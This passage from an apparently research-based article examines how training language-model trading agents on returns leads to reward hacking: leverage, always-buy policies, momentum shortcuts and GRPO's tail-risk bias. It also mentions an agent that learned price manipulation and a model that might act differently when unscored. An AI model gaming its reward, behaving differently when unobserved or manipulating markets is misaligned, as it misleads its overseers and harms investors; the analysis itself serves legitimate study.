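| Crash | 10% | −12% | −1 | −6 |
| Average | | −0.3% | +0.8 | −0.15 |

In a calm period, the position gains 1%, and the group's mean return and standard deviation are both 0.5%, so the position's advantage is +1. In a crash, the position loses 12%, the mean is −6% and the standard deviation is 6%, so its advantage is −1. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the 12% loss count no more than the 1% gain. Without this division, the updates correctly discourage the position.

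With two equal halves, the average standardized advantage is how often the position beats cash minus how often it does worse. It would still be +0.8 if the position lost 99% in a crash. The reverse position, which loses 1% in 90% of periods and gains 12% in the rest, has an expected return of 0.3% but an average advantage of −0.8. In this setting, dividing by the standard deviation rewards frequent small gains even when rare losses outweigh them.

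The effect has the same sign whatever share of the rollouts buys the position, so training pushes that share toward 100%. Once every rollout in a group buys the same amount, their rewards are equal. Even a crash then produces no return-based correction, with or without the division, because the group has no cash rollout to compare against.

A closely related problem occurs in forecasting. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of uncertain events and based the reward on the probability they had given to the actual outcome. In a simulation with known probabilities, ordinary GRPO pushed forecasts to the highest available value when the true probability was above 50% and to the lowest when it was below. The average gap between forecast and actual frequencies was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when they removed GRPO's division by the standard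 deviation of rewards.

Qwen3-4B, a small language model, showed the same pattern when trained to predict the results of gene experiments. Removing the division by the group's spread reduced the gap from 0.292 to 0.036. The share of correct yes-or-no predictions hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. PPO, which doesn't divide this way, also produced well-calibrated forecasts.

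Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, extended the analysis to events with more than two possible outcomes. They proved that, for large groups, the division has the same effect as changing the probability of each outcome. If outcome *k* has a true probability of *q*ₖ and the rewards have a standard deviation of *σ*ₖ when it occurs, the updates behave as if its probability were proportional to

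$$\frac{q_k}{\sigma_k}$$

In the trading example, a crash has a true probability of 10%, but rewards are 12 times as spread out in a crash as in a calm period. By the same formula, training with the division weights crashes as if they happened only 0.9% of the time. At that frequency, the position would have an expected return of about +0.9% instead of −0.3%.

Ye and colleagues also tested the division directly by training GLM-4.5-Air, a language model with 106 billion parameters, with and without it on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. Under two scoring rules, the division made the probability forecasts steadily worse during training but had no significant effect on how often the model's top choice was right. These experiments rewarded forecasts rather than trades, so they support the mechanism but don't show how much tail risk a trading model would learn to take.

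Researchers had already proposed dropping the division for a different reason. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) pointed out that the division gives extra weight to mathematics questions that a model almost always or almost never gets right. The paper introduced Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes both the division and an adjustment for answer length. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, recommends the same fix for this bias.

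The division is less harmful in mathematics because a correct answer stays correct. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, GRPO maximises a function that always rises with the success rate. The division changes how much effort goes into each question, but not which answer is best. In trading, the same decision can make or lose money depending on the market's next move, so giving less weight to some market outcomes can change which decision looks best.

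If a developer removes the division, updates after a crash become much larger. Dividing instead by one standard deviation for a whole batch of prompts, or by a fixed number, would keep updates manageable and largely preserve the difference between small and large losses. Capping each reward would not preserve that difference. If the developer limits rewards to between −5% and +5%, the position in the example earns an average of +0.4%, and training favours it again.

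## What does a model learn from a single rising or falling market?

In a rising market, a model can raise a return-based reward by buying every time. This requires no borrowing or unusual securities, so limits on leverage and position size don't prevent it.

Suppose the market gains 3% in 60% of ten-day periods and loses 3% in the rest. The table shows the average return per period in this market and in one that rises in only 40% of periods.

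| Strategy | Market rises 60% of the time | Market rises 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always buy | +0.6% | −0.6% |
| Always hold cash | 0 | 0 |
| Always sell short | −0.6% | +0.6% |
| Follow a forecast that is right 55% of the time | +0.3% | +0.3% |

Forecasting the market's direction correctly 55% of the time takes skill, and it makes money in both the rising and the falling market. But in the rising market it earns half as much as always buying.

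Combining the two doesn't help either. Over 100 periods with 60 rises and 40 falls, the forecaster predicts a fall before 27 of the rises and 22 of the falls. The market still rises 55% of the time after a forecast of a fall (27 out of 49), so buying remains the better choice. Always buying is the best policy for any model whose forecasts are less than 60% accurate, whether it has moderate skill or none.

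### Why the constant answer comes first

Always buying is also quick to learn, because every prompt provides evidence about it. In 1,000 independent prompts from the rising market, buying beats cash about 600 times and does worse about 400 times, a net of 200. If 2% of the prompts mention a dividend cut, and selling pays off in 55% of those cases, that clue gives 11 successes and 9 failures, a net of 2. A worthless clue would do at least that well 41% of the time, so the model can hardly tell the useful clue from noise.

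Neural networks often learn the best single answer to give regardless of the input before they learn to distinguish between inputs. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues, 2024) proved this for a simplified type of network and observed it in image-recognition networks and in people who spent three days learning to sort items into categories. These learners saw the correct answers, so the result applies to reinforcement learning only by analogy. The networks also moved past the constant answer because the images reliably indicated the right label. Market data indicate the right trade much less reliably, so a trading model has a much weaker incentive to move past a constant answer.

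Some language models lean toward buying before any training on returns. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, collected daily buy and sell calls on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly technology companies, from February to November 2026. Claude made 20 sell calls out of 1,109, Gemini 58 out of 685 and DeepSeek 205 out of 746. If a model chose to sell at random at Claude's rate, only about 14% of groups of eight rollouts would contain even one sell. Group-relative training can't reinforce an answer that no rollout gives, so a model like this could be slow to learn to sell even in a falling market. (Zhang's figures leave out hold decisions, which would give the training something else to compare with buying.)

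Developers sometimes add to a model's bias toward buying on purpose. Xiao and colleagues skewed their training labels toward buying, and defended this "structural bullish bias" by citing the market's long-term rise and the quality of the large companies they had chosen. The long-run record supports them, but the labels also directly teach the model to always answer "buy".

In a falling market, training favours staying in cash or, where the rules allow it, always selling short. The cash habit can be hard to undo when the market recovers, because if every rollout in a group stays in cash, they all earn the same return and training has no difference in returns to learn from. Always selling short would do more damage over time, since stock markets have historically risen.

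To discourage a similar collapse, in which the model calls most news neutral to avoid being wrong, *FinSMART* rewards a correct prediction more than it penalizes a wrong one. On its own, this kind of fix can encourage a different constant answer. If a correct call earned 1.5 points and a wrong one lost 1, always predicting a rise would earn an average of 0.5 points per call in a market that rises 60% of the time. *FinSMART* makes guessing harder by requiring a prediction to meet two separate market conditions before it earns a positive reward.

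*Factor Representation and Decision Making in Stock Markets Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tested agents trained in only one kind of market. One agent learned during the financial crisis and then traded without further training. Its portfolio stayed fairly stable through later declines but fell behind a buy-and-hold investor when the market rose in late 2010. Another agent, trained while the market was rising in 2006, stayed heavily invested and did worse than buy-and-hold during the crisis. The evidence is thin because the paper shows these results only as charts and gives 2007 as the start of its data, a year after the second agent's training.

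### About 25 market moves a year

The 1,000 prompts in the dividend example were independent, but real prompts overlap. With a ten-day holding period, prompts written on consecutive trading days share nine of their ten days. A year has about 252 trading days, so it contains only about 25 non-overlapping periods. A developer who writes a daily prompt for each of 500 stocks gets 126,000 tasks, but they cover only about 25 separate market moves. A one-year training window is realistic, since Trade-R1 used one.

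Twenty-five periods are too few to show whether the market tends to rise. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 15 of the 25 periods would be rises in 21% of years. One year of training can therefore teach a model to always buy in a market with no upward tendency. A developer would need about 150 separate periods, or six years, to have an 80% chance of detecting a market that truly rises in 60% of periods, using a 5% significance test. Detecting that a forecaster is right 55% of the time, rather than the 50% expected by chance, would take about 600 periods, or 24 years.

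Shorter holding periods produce more observations, but they don't make the estimate of the market's average return more precise. Each observation is noisier, and the market's average growth over a year depends only on its first and last prices. If stocks return 5 percentage points a year more than cash with a volatility of 16%, it takes about 41 years of data for their average return above cash to stand two standard errors above zero.

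Adding stocks doesn't help much with market direction either. If *n* stocks have an average pairwise correlation of *ρ*, they carry as much information about their common average return as this many independent stocks:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If stock returns have a correlation of 0.3 with each other, 500 stocks provide only as much evidence about the market's average return as 3.3 independent stocks would. Adding stocks does help a model learn which companies beat the others, because much of the difference between their returns is specific to each company.

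The problem also affects evaluation. Zhang could score 930 of Claude's calls, but they fell on only 160 dates and each covered 20 trading days, so they spanned only about eight non-overlapping periods. Claude's accuracy also varied with the market. When the Nasdaq-100 index had not fallen over the previous 20 days, Claude was right 48.1% of the time, and 53.2% of all stocks rose over the period a call covered. When the index had fallen, those figures were 62.8% and 61.9%. Zhang proved that if several models share a strong enough bias toward buying, the accuracy of their unanimous buy calls approaches the share of stocks that rise, regardless of what other information the models have.

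### Momentum as a shortcut

A model that has to choose between stocks can learn to buy whatever has gone up recently. Most trading prompts include past returns, so this rule is almost as easy to learn as "always buy", which isn't enough by itself to choose between stocks. In a market where the same companies keep leading, a model that follows the rule earns high rewards without analyzing the companies.

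A model can use company names in the same way. If one chipmaker rises through most of the training period, the model can learn to buy that chipmaker regardless of the news. One policy that Zhang tested, which combined the three models' calls, had an implied profit of $4.99 million. Micron contributed $2.74 million and AMD $2.50 million, while all the other stocks together lost $0.24 million. A model trained on those profits would have learned mainly to favor those two companies.

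The instructions in a prompt can also steer an agent toward recent returns. In *EvolveTrade* (2026), an agent based on GPT-5-mini traded through three separate months with different market conditions. On at least 90% of days in each month, it calculated the same five measures, including the past 20-day and 60-day returns, because it followed fixed instructions in its prompt. It hardly used other standard measures that might have suited the conditions better.

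Learning momentum arguably shouldn't count as a failure. *Momentum Crashes* (Daniel and Moskowitz, 2014) ranked US stocks each month from 1927 to 2013 by their returns over the previous year, leaving out the latest month. Before trading costs, the top tenth went on to earn 15.3% a year more than cash and the bottom tenth 2.5% less, while the whole market earned 7.7% more. Researchers have found similar patterns in other countries and in bonds, currencies and commodities. A model that discovers momentum has therefore learned something true about markets, and an investor who wants momentum exposure may be happy to use that model.

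Momentum sometimes reverses violently, and a model trained in one persistent market won't have a reversal in its training data. From March to May 2009, the bottom tenth of stocks by past return gained 163% while the top tenth gained 8%. In July and August 1932, the gains were 232% and 32%. An investor who had bought the winners and sold the losers short would have lost heavily.

Of the strategy's 15 worst months, 14 came after the market had fallen over the previous two years, and the market rose in all 15. After a large fall, the biggest losers tend to be stocks with high market betas, sometimes above 3, while the winners may have betas below 0.5. If the market then rebounds by 10%, the losers gain about 30% and the winners about 5%, so a strategy that buys winners and shorts losers loses about 25 percentage points. A model that can't sell short would only miss most of the recovery. After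 a long rise, however, the recent winners are more likely to have high betas, so the same model would lose more than the market in the next decline.

Daniel and Moskowitz also built a version of the momentum strategy that changes its position size according to forecasts of momentum's return and volatility, which roughly doubled the ordinary strategy's Sharpe ratio. Knowing when to reduce a momentum position is much closer to transferable skill than always buying winners, but they had 87 years of data to study the crashes.

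Training on returns can also remove a model's tendency to expect recent winners to keep winning. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, asked Qwen3-32B, an open language model, to predict the next month's return for companies in the S&P 500 from their previous twelve monthly returns. For each extra percentage point a stock had gained in the latest month, the model's forecast was 0.39 points higher, while the actual return was 0.05 points lower. Telling the model to act as a sophisticated rational investor slightly strengthened this tendency, and explicitly warning it against extrapolating recent trends reduced the 0.39 only to 0.23.

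The model was then trained to reproduce actual returns from 2001 to 2011 and tested on 2016 to 2024. Its response to the latest month's return changed from +0.39 to −0.12, and the relationship between its forecasts and actual returns changed from weakly negative to weakly positive. This was supervised learning, with no trades and no return-based reward, but it shows that training on market outcomes can stop a model from chasing winners when the data contain reversals. One-month returns are a favourable case, because short-term reversals are common enough that momentum researchers usually leave out the latest month.

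### Training traders with and without bubbles

The clearest evidence that market experience changes what an agent learns is a simulation study, *Once Burned, Twice Shy?* Zhu, Vyetrenko and colleagues (2023) trained five agents with the same reward and learning method (PPO). The only intended difference was the share of training scenarios that contained a price bubble: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

The simulated market traded one stock, whose underlying value drifted within a narrow range. Its other participants followed fixed rules:

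- 50 value traders bought when the price was below their estimate of the stock's value and sold when it was above.
- 500 noise traders placed occasional random orders.
- Eight momentum traders followed recent price trends.
- Five herding traders also followed trends, but with orders that executed immediately at whatever price was available.
- A market maker offered to buy and sell throughout.

The herding traders created the bubbles by rushing to trade in the same direction, which pushed the price above or below its underlying value. The simulation stopped them from placing orders 12,000 seconds into each trading day, and the value traders then pushed the price back. The scenarios without bubbles had no herding traders.

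Once a minute, the learning agent could buy or sell a fixed number of shares, or do nothing. Its inputs were the price, its own holdings, recent volatility, the balance of waiting buy and sell orders, and five measures of momentum, but not the underlying value. Its raw-return reward was the change in the total value of its cash and shares since the previous minute.

The researchers then tested each trained agent on 1,000 new bubble scenarios. The table compares the agent that had never seen a bubble with the one trained only on bubbles.

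| Result in the bubble tests | No bubbles in training | Only bubbles in training |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit, as a share of starting cash | 44.6% | 98.8% |
| Average bubble size, in the simulation's price units | 7,936 | 6,366 |
| Average bubble duration | 4,084 seconds | 3,029 seconds |

The agent with 25% bubble scenarios earned 70.6% on average. The standard deviation of profit between runs was 275% of starting cash for the agent without bubble experience and similar for the others, so experience raised the average profit without making it reliable.

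In one example, the agent without bubble experience kept buying as the price rose, which roughly doubled the bubble's size. It couldn't sell its shares fast enough when the price collapsed, and took a large loss. In the same scenario, the agent trained on bubbles sold as the price rose and made a profit as it came back down. The price stayed within 1% of the underlying value, compared with a gap of more than 2.5% when neither agent took part.

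The researchers also estimated which inputs drove each agent's decisions. The agent without bubble experience relied on the order balance, its own holdings and 60-minute momentum, and tended to buy when others were buying. The agent trained on bubbles relied more on two-hour and three-hour momentum, and sold after long rises. The researchers compared the first agent to a momentum trader and the second to a value trader. But the second agent never saw the stock's value, so it learned a rule about prices that have moved too far.

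The experiment strongly supports the idea that one reward can teach opposite strategies in different markets. It provides weaker evidence on whether varied training produces a better all-round trader. Every test contained a bubble, which favoured the agent trained only on bubbles, and the paper doesn't report how that agent would have done in calm markets. A fixed rule also made the bubbles burst. The comparison appears to use one trained agent for each level of experience, so it can't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

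In *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024), two reinforcement-learning agents each learned how quickly to sell a holding, and they kept the same selling schedules when tested at a very different level of volatility. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) trained a language model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to act as a firm in a simulated price war. The market-health score was 0.64 after training only in easy conditions and 0.62 after training in mixed conditions, so variety brought no clear benefit there. Neither experiment rewarded investment returns. A direct test would train separate copies of a language model on returns from rising, falling and mixed markets, then test each copy in every kind of market.

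### Training on more than one kind of market

The most obvious remedy is to train on a period that includes long rises, crashes and recoveries. The bubble simulation supports this, but real history offers few examples of each, and a language model may have memorized what happened in 2008 or 2020. Gao and colleagues reduced this risk by hiding company names and dates. Training only on events after the model's knowledge cutoff is safer, but if the cutoff was a year ago, that leaves about 25 ten-day periods, all from a single rising or falling market.

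Hiding names and dates stops a model from learning to buy particular companies, but the model can still learn to be optimistic about stocks in general. After Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on anonymous price histories, its average forecast was a monthly gain of 2.9%, while the actual average was 1.1%. At least three quarters of its forecasts were gains of about 1% or more, but a quarter of the stocks' actual returns were losses of 3.8% or worse. It is also harder to hide a company's identity in news and filings, since a description of its products can identify it.

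Another option is to give rising and falling periods equal total weight in training. In the market that rises 60% of the time, counting each falling period 1.5 times as much as each rising one reduces the average reward for always buying to zero. Following a forecast that is right 55% of the time then earns more reward than always buying. But the model also learns that rises and falls are equally likely. If the real market keeps rising 60% of the time, following the forecast earns 0.3% per period, while always buying earns 0.6%. A developer could avoid this lower return by deciding separately how much of the market to hold and using the model only to choose stocks.

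This kind of weighting uses hindsight to label the periods. If the developer defines regimes by what investors knew at the time, such as whether the market had recently fallen, always buying may be profitable in every regime. In Zhang's data, more than half of stocks rose in each regime, and the share was higher after a fall. Equal weighting also makes estimates noisier when one regime is rare. If 20 rising periods and five falling ones each get half the total weight, the 25 periods provide only as much information as 16 equally weighted ones.

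A developer can also add a mirror image of each price history, in which every rise becomes a fall of the same size. Always buying then earns nothing on average, but momentum, the strategy of buying recent winners, still makes money. If stock A rose and kept rising while stock B fell and kept falling, the mirror image swaps their roles. The method needs numerical data, because nobody can simply reverse a news story about record profits. Real markets also tend to fall faster than they rise, so the mirrored histories would contain unusual slow declines and sudden jumps. None of the experiments described here directly tested mirrored histories or equal weighting on a language model trained on returns.

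Both approaches should be easy to check for leftover bias toward buying. *Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) uses a test that gives a model equal amounts of positive and negative evidence about a stock and asks it to buy or sell. The score is buys minus sells, divided by the total number of decisions, so a model that buys 80 times out of 100 scores 0.6. Running the test before and after training would show whether the rewards had pushed the model toward giving the same answer every time.

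Developers have also tested switching between trading policies as conditions change. In *Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching*, Asadi and Safabakhsh (2026) trained five policies with different reinforcement-learning methods. Their system finds the three past episodes most similar to the last 22 trading days and gives a language model a summary of how each policy performed after those episodes. The language model then chooses which policy to use.

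In the stock market, the switching system returned 34% in total with a Sharpe ratio of 0.96. The fixed policy used for comparison returned 26% with a Sharpe ratio of 0.74, and both had a maximum drawdown of 26%. However, in separate results for the five policies, each returned more than 26% on its own. One returned 38% with a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, and another returned 33% with a Sharpe ratio of 0.96. In cryptocurrencies and foreign exchange, too, at least one single policy did about as well as the switching system. Each result comes from a single run, and the stock return fell to about 25% when a weaker language model chose the policies. The advantage of switching is therefore uncertain.

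Switching also doesn't fix the original reward problem. A policy trained only on rising markets can still learn to always buy, and one trained only on falling markets to always hold cash. The system then depends on recognising which market it is in, which is the same forecasting skill that would take about 24 years of ten-day periods to detect.

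## Is this a case of Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England. In the 1970s, governments hoped to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply, because the two had moved together. After the targets were set, banks changed their behaviour and the relationship weakened. In 1975 Goodhart wrote that statistical patterns tend to break down once someone relies on them "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later popularised a shorter version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

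Return-based rewards seem to fit Goodhart's law. Among ordinary investors, better judgement goes with somewhat higher returns, so rewarding returns looks reasonable. But the law doesn't explain why this relationship breaks down. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

### Four ways the link can break

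In the regressional case, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for luck. Suppose skill varies between investors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points a year, and luck adds a standard deviation of 7 points. If both follow bell curves and an investor beats the average by 20 points, about 1.5 points probably come from skill (20 × 4/53) and the rest from luck. Selection still favours skill, but only slightly. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* questions whether this belongs under Goodhart's law. The objection is partly convincing, because Goodhart described a relationship that collapses, while the relationship between returns and skill was noisy from the start.

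Extremal effects appear when optimization pushes the measure outside its usual range. If the market earns 8 points more than cash, investors with betas between 0.9 and 1.1 differ in return by at most 1.6 points because of market exposure. If their leverage ranges from 1 to 10, exposure can account for a difference of up to 72 points, and ranking them by return mostly ranks them by leverage.

In the causal form of Goodhart's law, someone changes the measure without affecting the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters test scores, which doesn't help students learn. A model that borrows to buy more of an index fund likewise raises its expected return without getting better at judging companies.

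The adversarial category covers cases with a second agent, including the "cobra effect", in which someone responds to an incentive by changing a cause of the measure that had previously been constant or unobserved. The name comes from a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. Market beta fits this description well. Beta hardly matters when every investor's is near 1, but a model rewarded for returns can raise its own.

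A cobra effect needs only an incentive, but the stricter kind of adversarial effect also needs an agent with its own aims that picks positions because they fool the measure. Foster and Young's unskilled manager, who sells options to fake a good record, is a clear human example. A trained model could hold the same positions merely because training reinforced them. If a model dropped such positions when it believed nobody was scoring it, that would be evidence of the stricter kind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) judged the models in its experiments too weak for adversarial strategies, but expected that later systems might be capable of them.

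Ordinary optimization can produce regressional, extremal and causal effects, because the first two need only selection and the third needs only an action that moves the measure. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, trained an agent to maximise profit in a simulated market where its own trades moved the price. The agent had to start and finish with no shares, so it couldn't profit just by holding them. An order ten times as large had only about 1.26 times the lasting effect on the price, so an agent could push the price up with many small purchases and then sell in a few large orders.

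At intermediate volatility, the agent found a profitable way to manipulate prices without being told how they responded to trades. At high volatility, neither it nor the other methods could find one. Training on past prices prevents this kind of manipulation because recorded prices don't react to the model's orders, but live trading would make it possible again.

### When is a reward hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. Let *J*₁ be a policy's expected score on the true goal and *J*₂ its expected score on the proxy, the measure that training uses in its place. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, *π* and *π*′, that the scores rank in opposite orders:

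$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Suppose the true goal is alpha and the proxy is raw return. Cash pays 4% and the market has an expected return of 9%.

| Policy | Expected return | Expected alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled stock picking with a beta of 1 | 11% | 2 points |
| Index fund with double leverage | 14% | 0 |

The leveraged index fund has a higher expected return than the stock picker but a lower alpha, so the reward is hackable. If the developer bans borrowing, the fund's expected return drops to 9%, and ranking by return agrees with ranking by alpha. But a basket of stocks with a beta of 1.6 and no alpha has an expected return of 12%, so the rankings disagree again.

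Return and alpha disagree more often when policies can choose at random. Suppose the only options are the skilled stock picker, the unleveraged index fund and cash. Return and alpha don't rank any two of them in opposite orders. Now add a policy that flips a coin between the stock picker and cash. Its expected return is 7.5% and its expected alpha is 1 point, so it has more alpha than the index fund but a lower return. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every random policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true goal does, or if one of the two scores is the same for every policy.

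By this standard almost any practical reward is hackable, and Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict. A hackable reward also won't necessarily be hacked. In the coin-flip example, the skilled policy still has the highest return, so successful training would find it. But when leverage is available, a policy with no skill has the highest return.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition. A proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true goal under a base policy, but the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on that goal than the base policy did. By this definition, a model that learns to buy a leveraged index fund has hacked its reward if it started with 1 point of alpha and gave that up for the fund, but not if it started with no alpha to lose.

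In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) make a similar distinction between a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimizing the measure is useless, and a strong one, where it is harmful. They prove that the version that applies depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal takes extreme values.

### Heavy tails and the penalty for drifting

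Developers often try to limit reward hacking by penalising the model for drifting away from its original behaviour. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives answer *x* with probability *Q*(*x*) and the trained model gives it with probability *P*(*x*), then

$$D_{KL}(P \| Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a penalty on KL divergence from the original model can fail when the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. In that case, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence but are no more useful than the original model.

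They do this by making extremely high-reward answers slightly more common. The table compares two original models. One has heavy-tailed rewards, with a 1/*t*³ chance of a reward above *t*, and the other has rewards that follow a standard bell curve. In each row, the chance of a reward above *t* rises to 1/*t*, which adds at least 1 to the average reward.

| Threshold *t* | New chance of exceeding it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, bell curve |
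|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 5 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 500 |

The penalty for chasing rarer and larger rewards shrinks with a heavy tail but becomes prohibitive with a bell curve. Kwa and colleagues also prove that relaxing the penalty eventually makes the true value as high as desired, provided the true value has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of it.

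Market returns are heavy-tailed, but that alone doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. The proof makes answers more common according to their average reward, and a model can choose a stock but not what the market does next. A stock with a tiny chance of rising a thousandfold may still have an ordinary expected return. (Repeated training on the same dates is different, because the model can memorise which stock made the huge gain.)

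The conditions could hold if the model were allowed to write any number as its leverage, because expected return above cash is proportional to leverage. Suppose the original model writes a leverage above *L* with probability 1/*L*³. Raising the share of answers with leverage above 1,000 to 0.1% would roughly double the model's average expected return above cash, with a KL divergence from the original model of only about 0.01.

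Position limits prevent any single stock from producing an extreme reward. With at most 5% of capital in each stock and no borrowing, even a stock that rises tenfold adds only 45 percentage points to the portfolio's return. Clipping the reward also works, but Kwa and colleagues warn that it leaves a trading agent with no incentive to take account of huge gains or losses.

Group-relative training also imposes a limit, because dividing by the group's standard deviation means that no rollout in a group of eight can have an advantage above √7, or about 2.65, however large its return. This doesn't remove the danger. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with a KL penalty to train a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model, and made the rewards heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of 6, 8 and 10. As the model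 drifted, the training reward generally kept rising, while the score from a stronger evaluator rose and then collapsed.

A different penalty, based on Rényi divergence, kept the evaluator's score much more stable because it penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. But its guarantee doesn't cover tails as heavy as 1/*t*³, so the developer of a trading model would still need position limits.

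The KL penalty also has a simpler weakness that is probably more important for trading. The penalty depends on how far behaviour has moved from the original model's, and some harmful changes are small. If the original model buys 80% of the time, a change to always buying can produce a KL divergence as low as log(1/0.8), or 0.22. If it already buys 98% of the time, as Claude did in Zhang's data on daily buy and sell calls, the divergence can be as low as 0.02. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that the penalty works fairly well with ordinary learned reward models, but a penalty strong enough to prevent a change this small would prevent most useful learning too.

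### What if return is the real goal?

The strongest objection to calling this Goodhart's law is that return may be what the user wants. Kwa and colleagues themselves write that a stock-trading agent should be rewarded by profit. If the user can bear the losses, a model that borrows to buy stocks is doing what it was trained to do, and return is not a proxy for some other goal.

Volatility may not matter much to such an owner either. A firm that splits its capital equally among 10,000 independent bets, each with a 55% chance of winning at even money, has an expected gain of 10% with a volatility of only about 1%. Like Kelly's gambler, who bets a fixed dollar each week, the firm has no reason to want each bet to be cautious.

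But stock positions are rarely independent. If those bets had a correlation of 0.3 with each other, the firm's volatility would be about 55%, and adding more bets would barely reduce it. An owner who tolerates risk only because it averages out should therefore object to a model that fills every position with market exposure, though a truly risk-neutral owner wouldn't mind.

But even a risk-neutral owner doesn't need a trained model to get market exposure. Anyone who can borrow at the cash rate can buy the leveraged index fund in the earlier example and expect the same 14%. The model is worth paying for only if it adds to that return.

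Sun and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3-8B that returned between 37.6% and 39.4% on Chinese stocks from July to October 2025, while the index returned 17.9%. But the index had a higher Sharpe ratio, at 3.31 compared with at most 3.07 for the models. An investor who borrowed at the cash rate to hold enough of the index to match a model's volatility would have earned more than that model. Four months is too short to settle which approach is better, but the higher raw returns are not evidence that the models added value.

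The objection is stronger for investors who can't borrow, since a model that finds high-beta stocks gives them market exposure they might struggle to get otherwise. It is weakest when the developer wanted the model to learn judgement. A developer who only wanted a rule to buy as much of the market as possible would have little reason to train a language model on news and company filings.

Return could be the wrong goal or a poor measure of the right one. A useful test is to imagine that the developer could reward each decision's true expected return, with luck removed. Behaviour that still earned a high reward would point to a badly chosen goal, while behaviour that no longer did would point to a measurement problem.

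| Behaviour | Effect on true expected return | Source of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing to buy more of the market | Raises it | Choice of goal |
| Filling a portfolio with high-beta stocks | Raises it | Choice of goal |
| Picking a volatile stock that happened to win | None | Measurement |
| Holding a zero-return, crash-prone position in a sample without crashes | None | Measurement |
| Always buying after training in one rising year | Depends on the market's long-run return | Possibly both |

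The first two rows are problems only if the model's owner dislikes risk or wants the model to show judgement. More data won't solve them, because a longer history would teach the model even more reliably that borrowing to buy stocks makes money on average. A different reward can remove that incentive. Measurement problems, by contrast, need more data or better estimates of risk.

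## Where do the returns of today's AI trading agents come from?

Most AI agents in public trading tests are general-purpose language models. A program sends the model prices, account details and sometimes news, and the model replies with orders. There is no public evidence that developers trained these models on investment returns, so the agents' results show the behaviour that training on returns would start from, but not what it would teach. If a model already favours volatile stocks, or borrows when its account allows it, a return-based reward can reinforce that behaviour from the start of training.

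### Ten models on Chinese stocks

For the KTD-FIN benchmark in *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu and colleagues gave ten models, each from a different company, a simulated account of one million yuan to invest in stocks from China's CSI 300 index. The test covered 548 trading days from January 2024 to April 2026. The agents could put all their money into one stock, but they couldn't borrow or sell short. Their research tools supplied prices and measures calculated from them, but no news or company financial statements.

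To keep the models from relying on memory, the benchmark replaced company names with labels such as "asset_0042" and dates with day numbers. When the researchers asked ten models to identify 200 disguised combinations of stock and date, no model's first guess named the right stock more than 3% of the time. The disguise also changed the reasons models gave for trades. With real names visible, Step-3.5-Flash justified one purchase by calling the company a "liquor leader", although its data contained only prices. With names hidden, it cited only price patterns.

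To separate exposure from skill, the benchmark explains every stock's return on every day with a regression:

$$r_{i,t} = f_{0,t} + \sum_{k} x_{i,k,t-1}\,\lambda_{k,t} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Here *r* is the return of stock *i* on day *t*, and *f*₀ is the part common to all stocks. The variable *x* is the stock's exposure to style *k* on the previous day, measured in standard deviations from the average stock, and *λ* is the return earned per unit of that exposure. The term *ε* is the rest of the stock's return.

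Suppose the common return is 1% and volatile stocks earn an extra 0.5% per standard deviation. A stock two standard deviations more volatile than average should rise 2%. If it rises only 1.7%, the remainder is −0.3%, and an agent with 10% of its money in the stock gets −0.03 percentage points of selection alpha from it that day. Because the method uses each day's holdings, it can track an agent's moves between styles, which a single regression on a year of portfolio returns would average together.

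| Model | Total return | Market (points) | Style (points) | Selection alpha (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0% | +42.5 | +15.5 | −4.7 |
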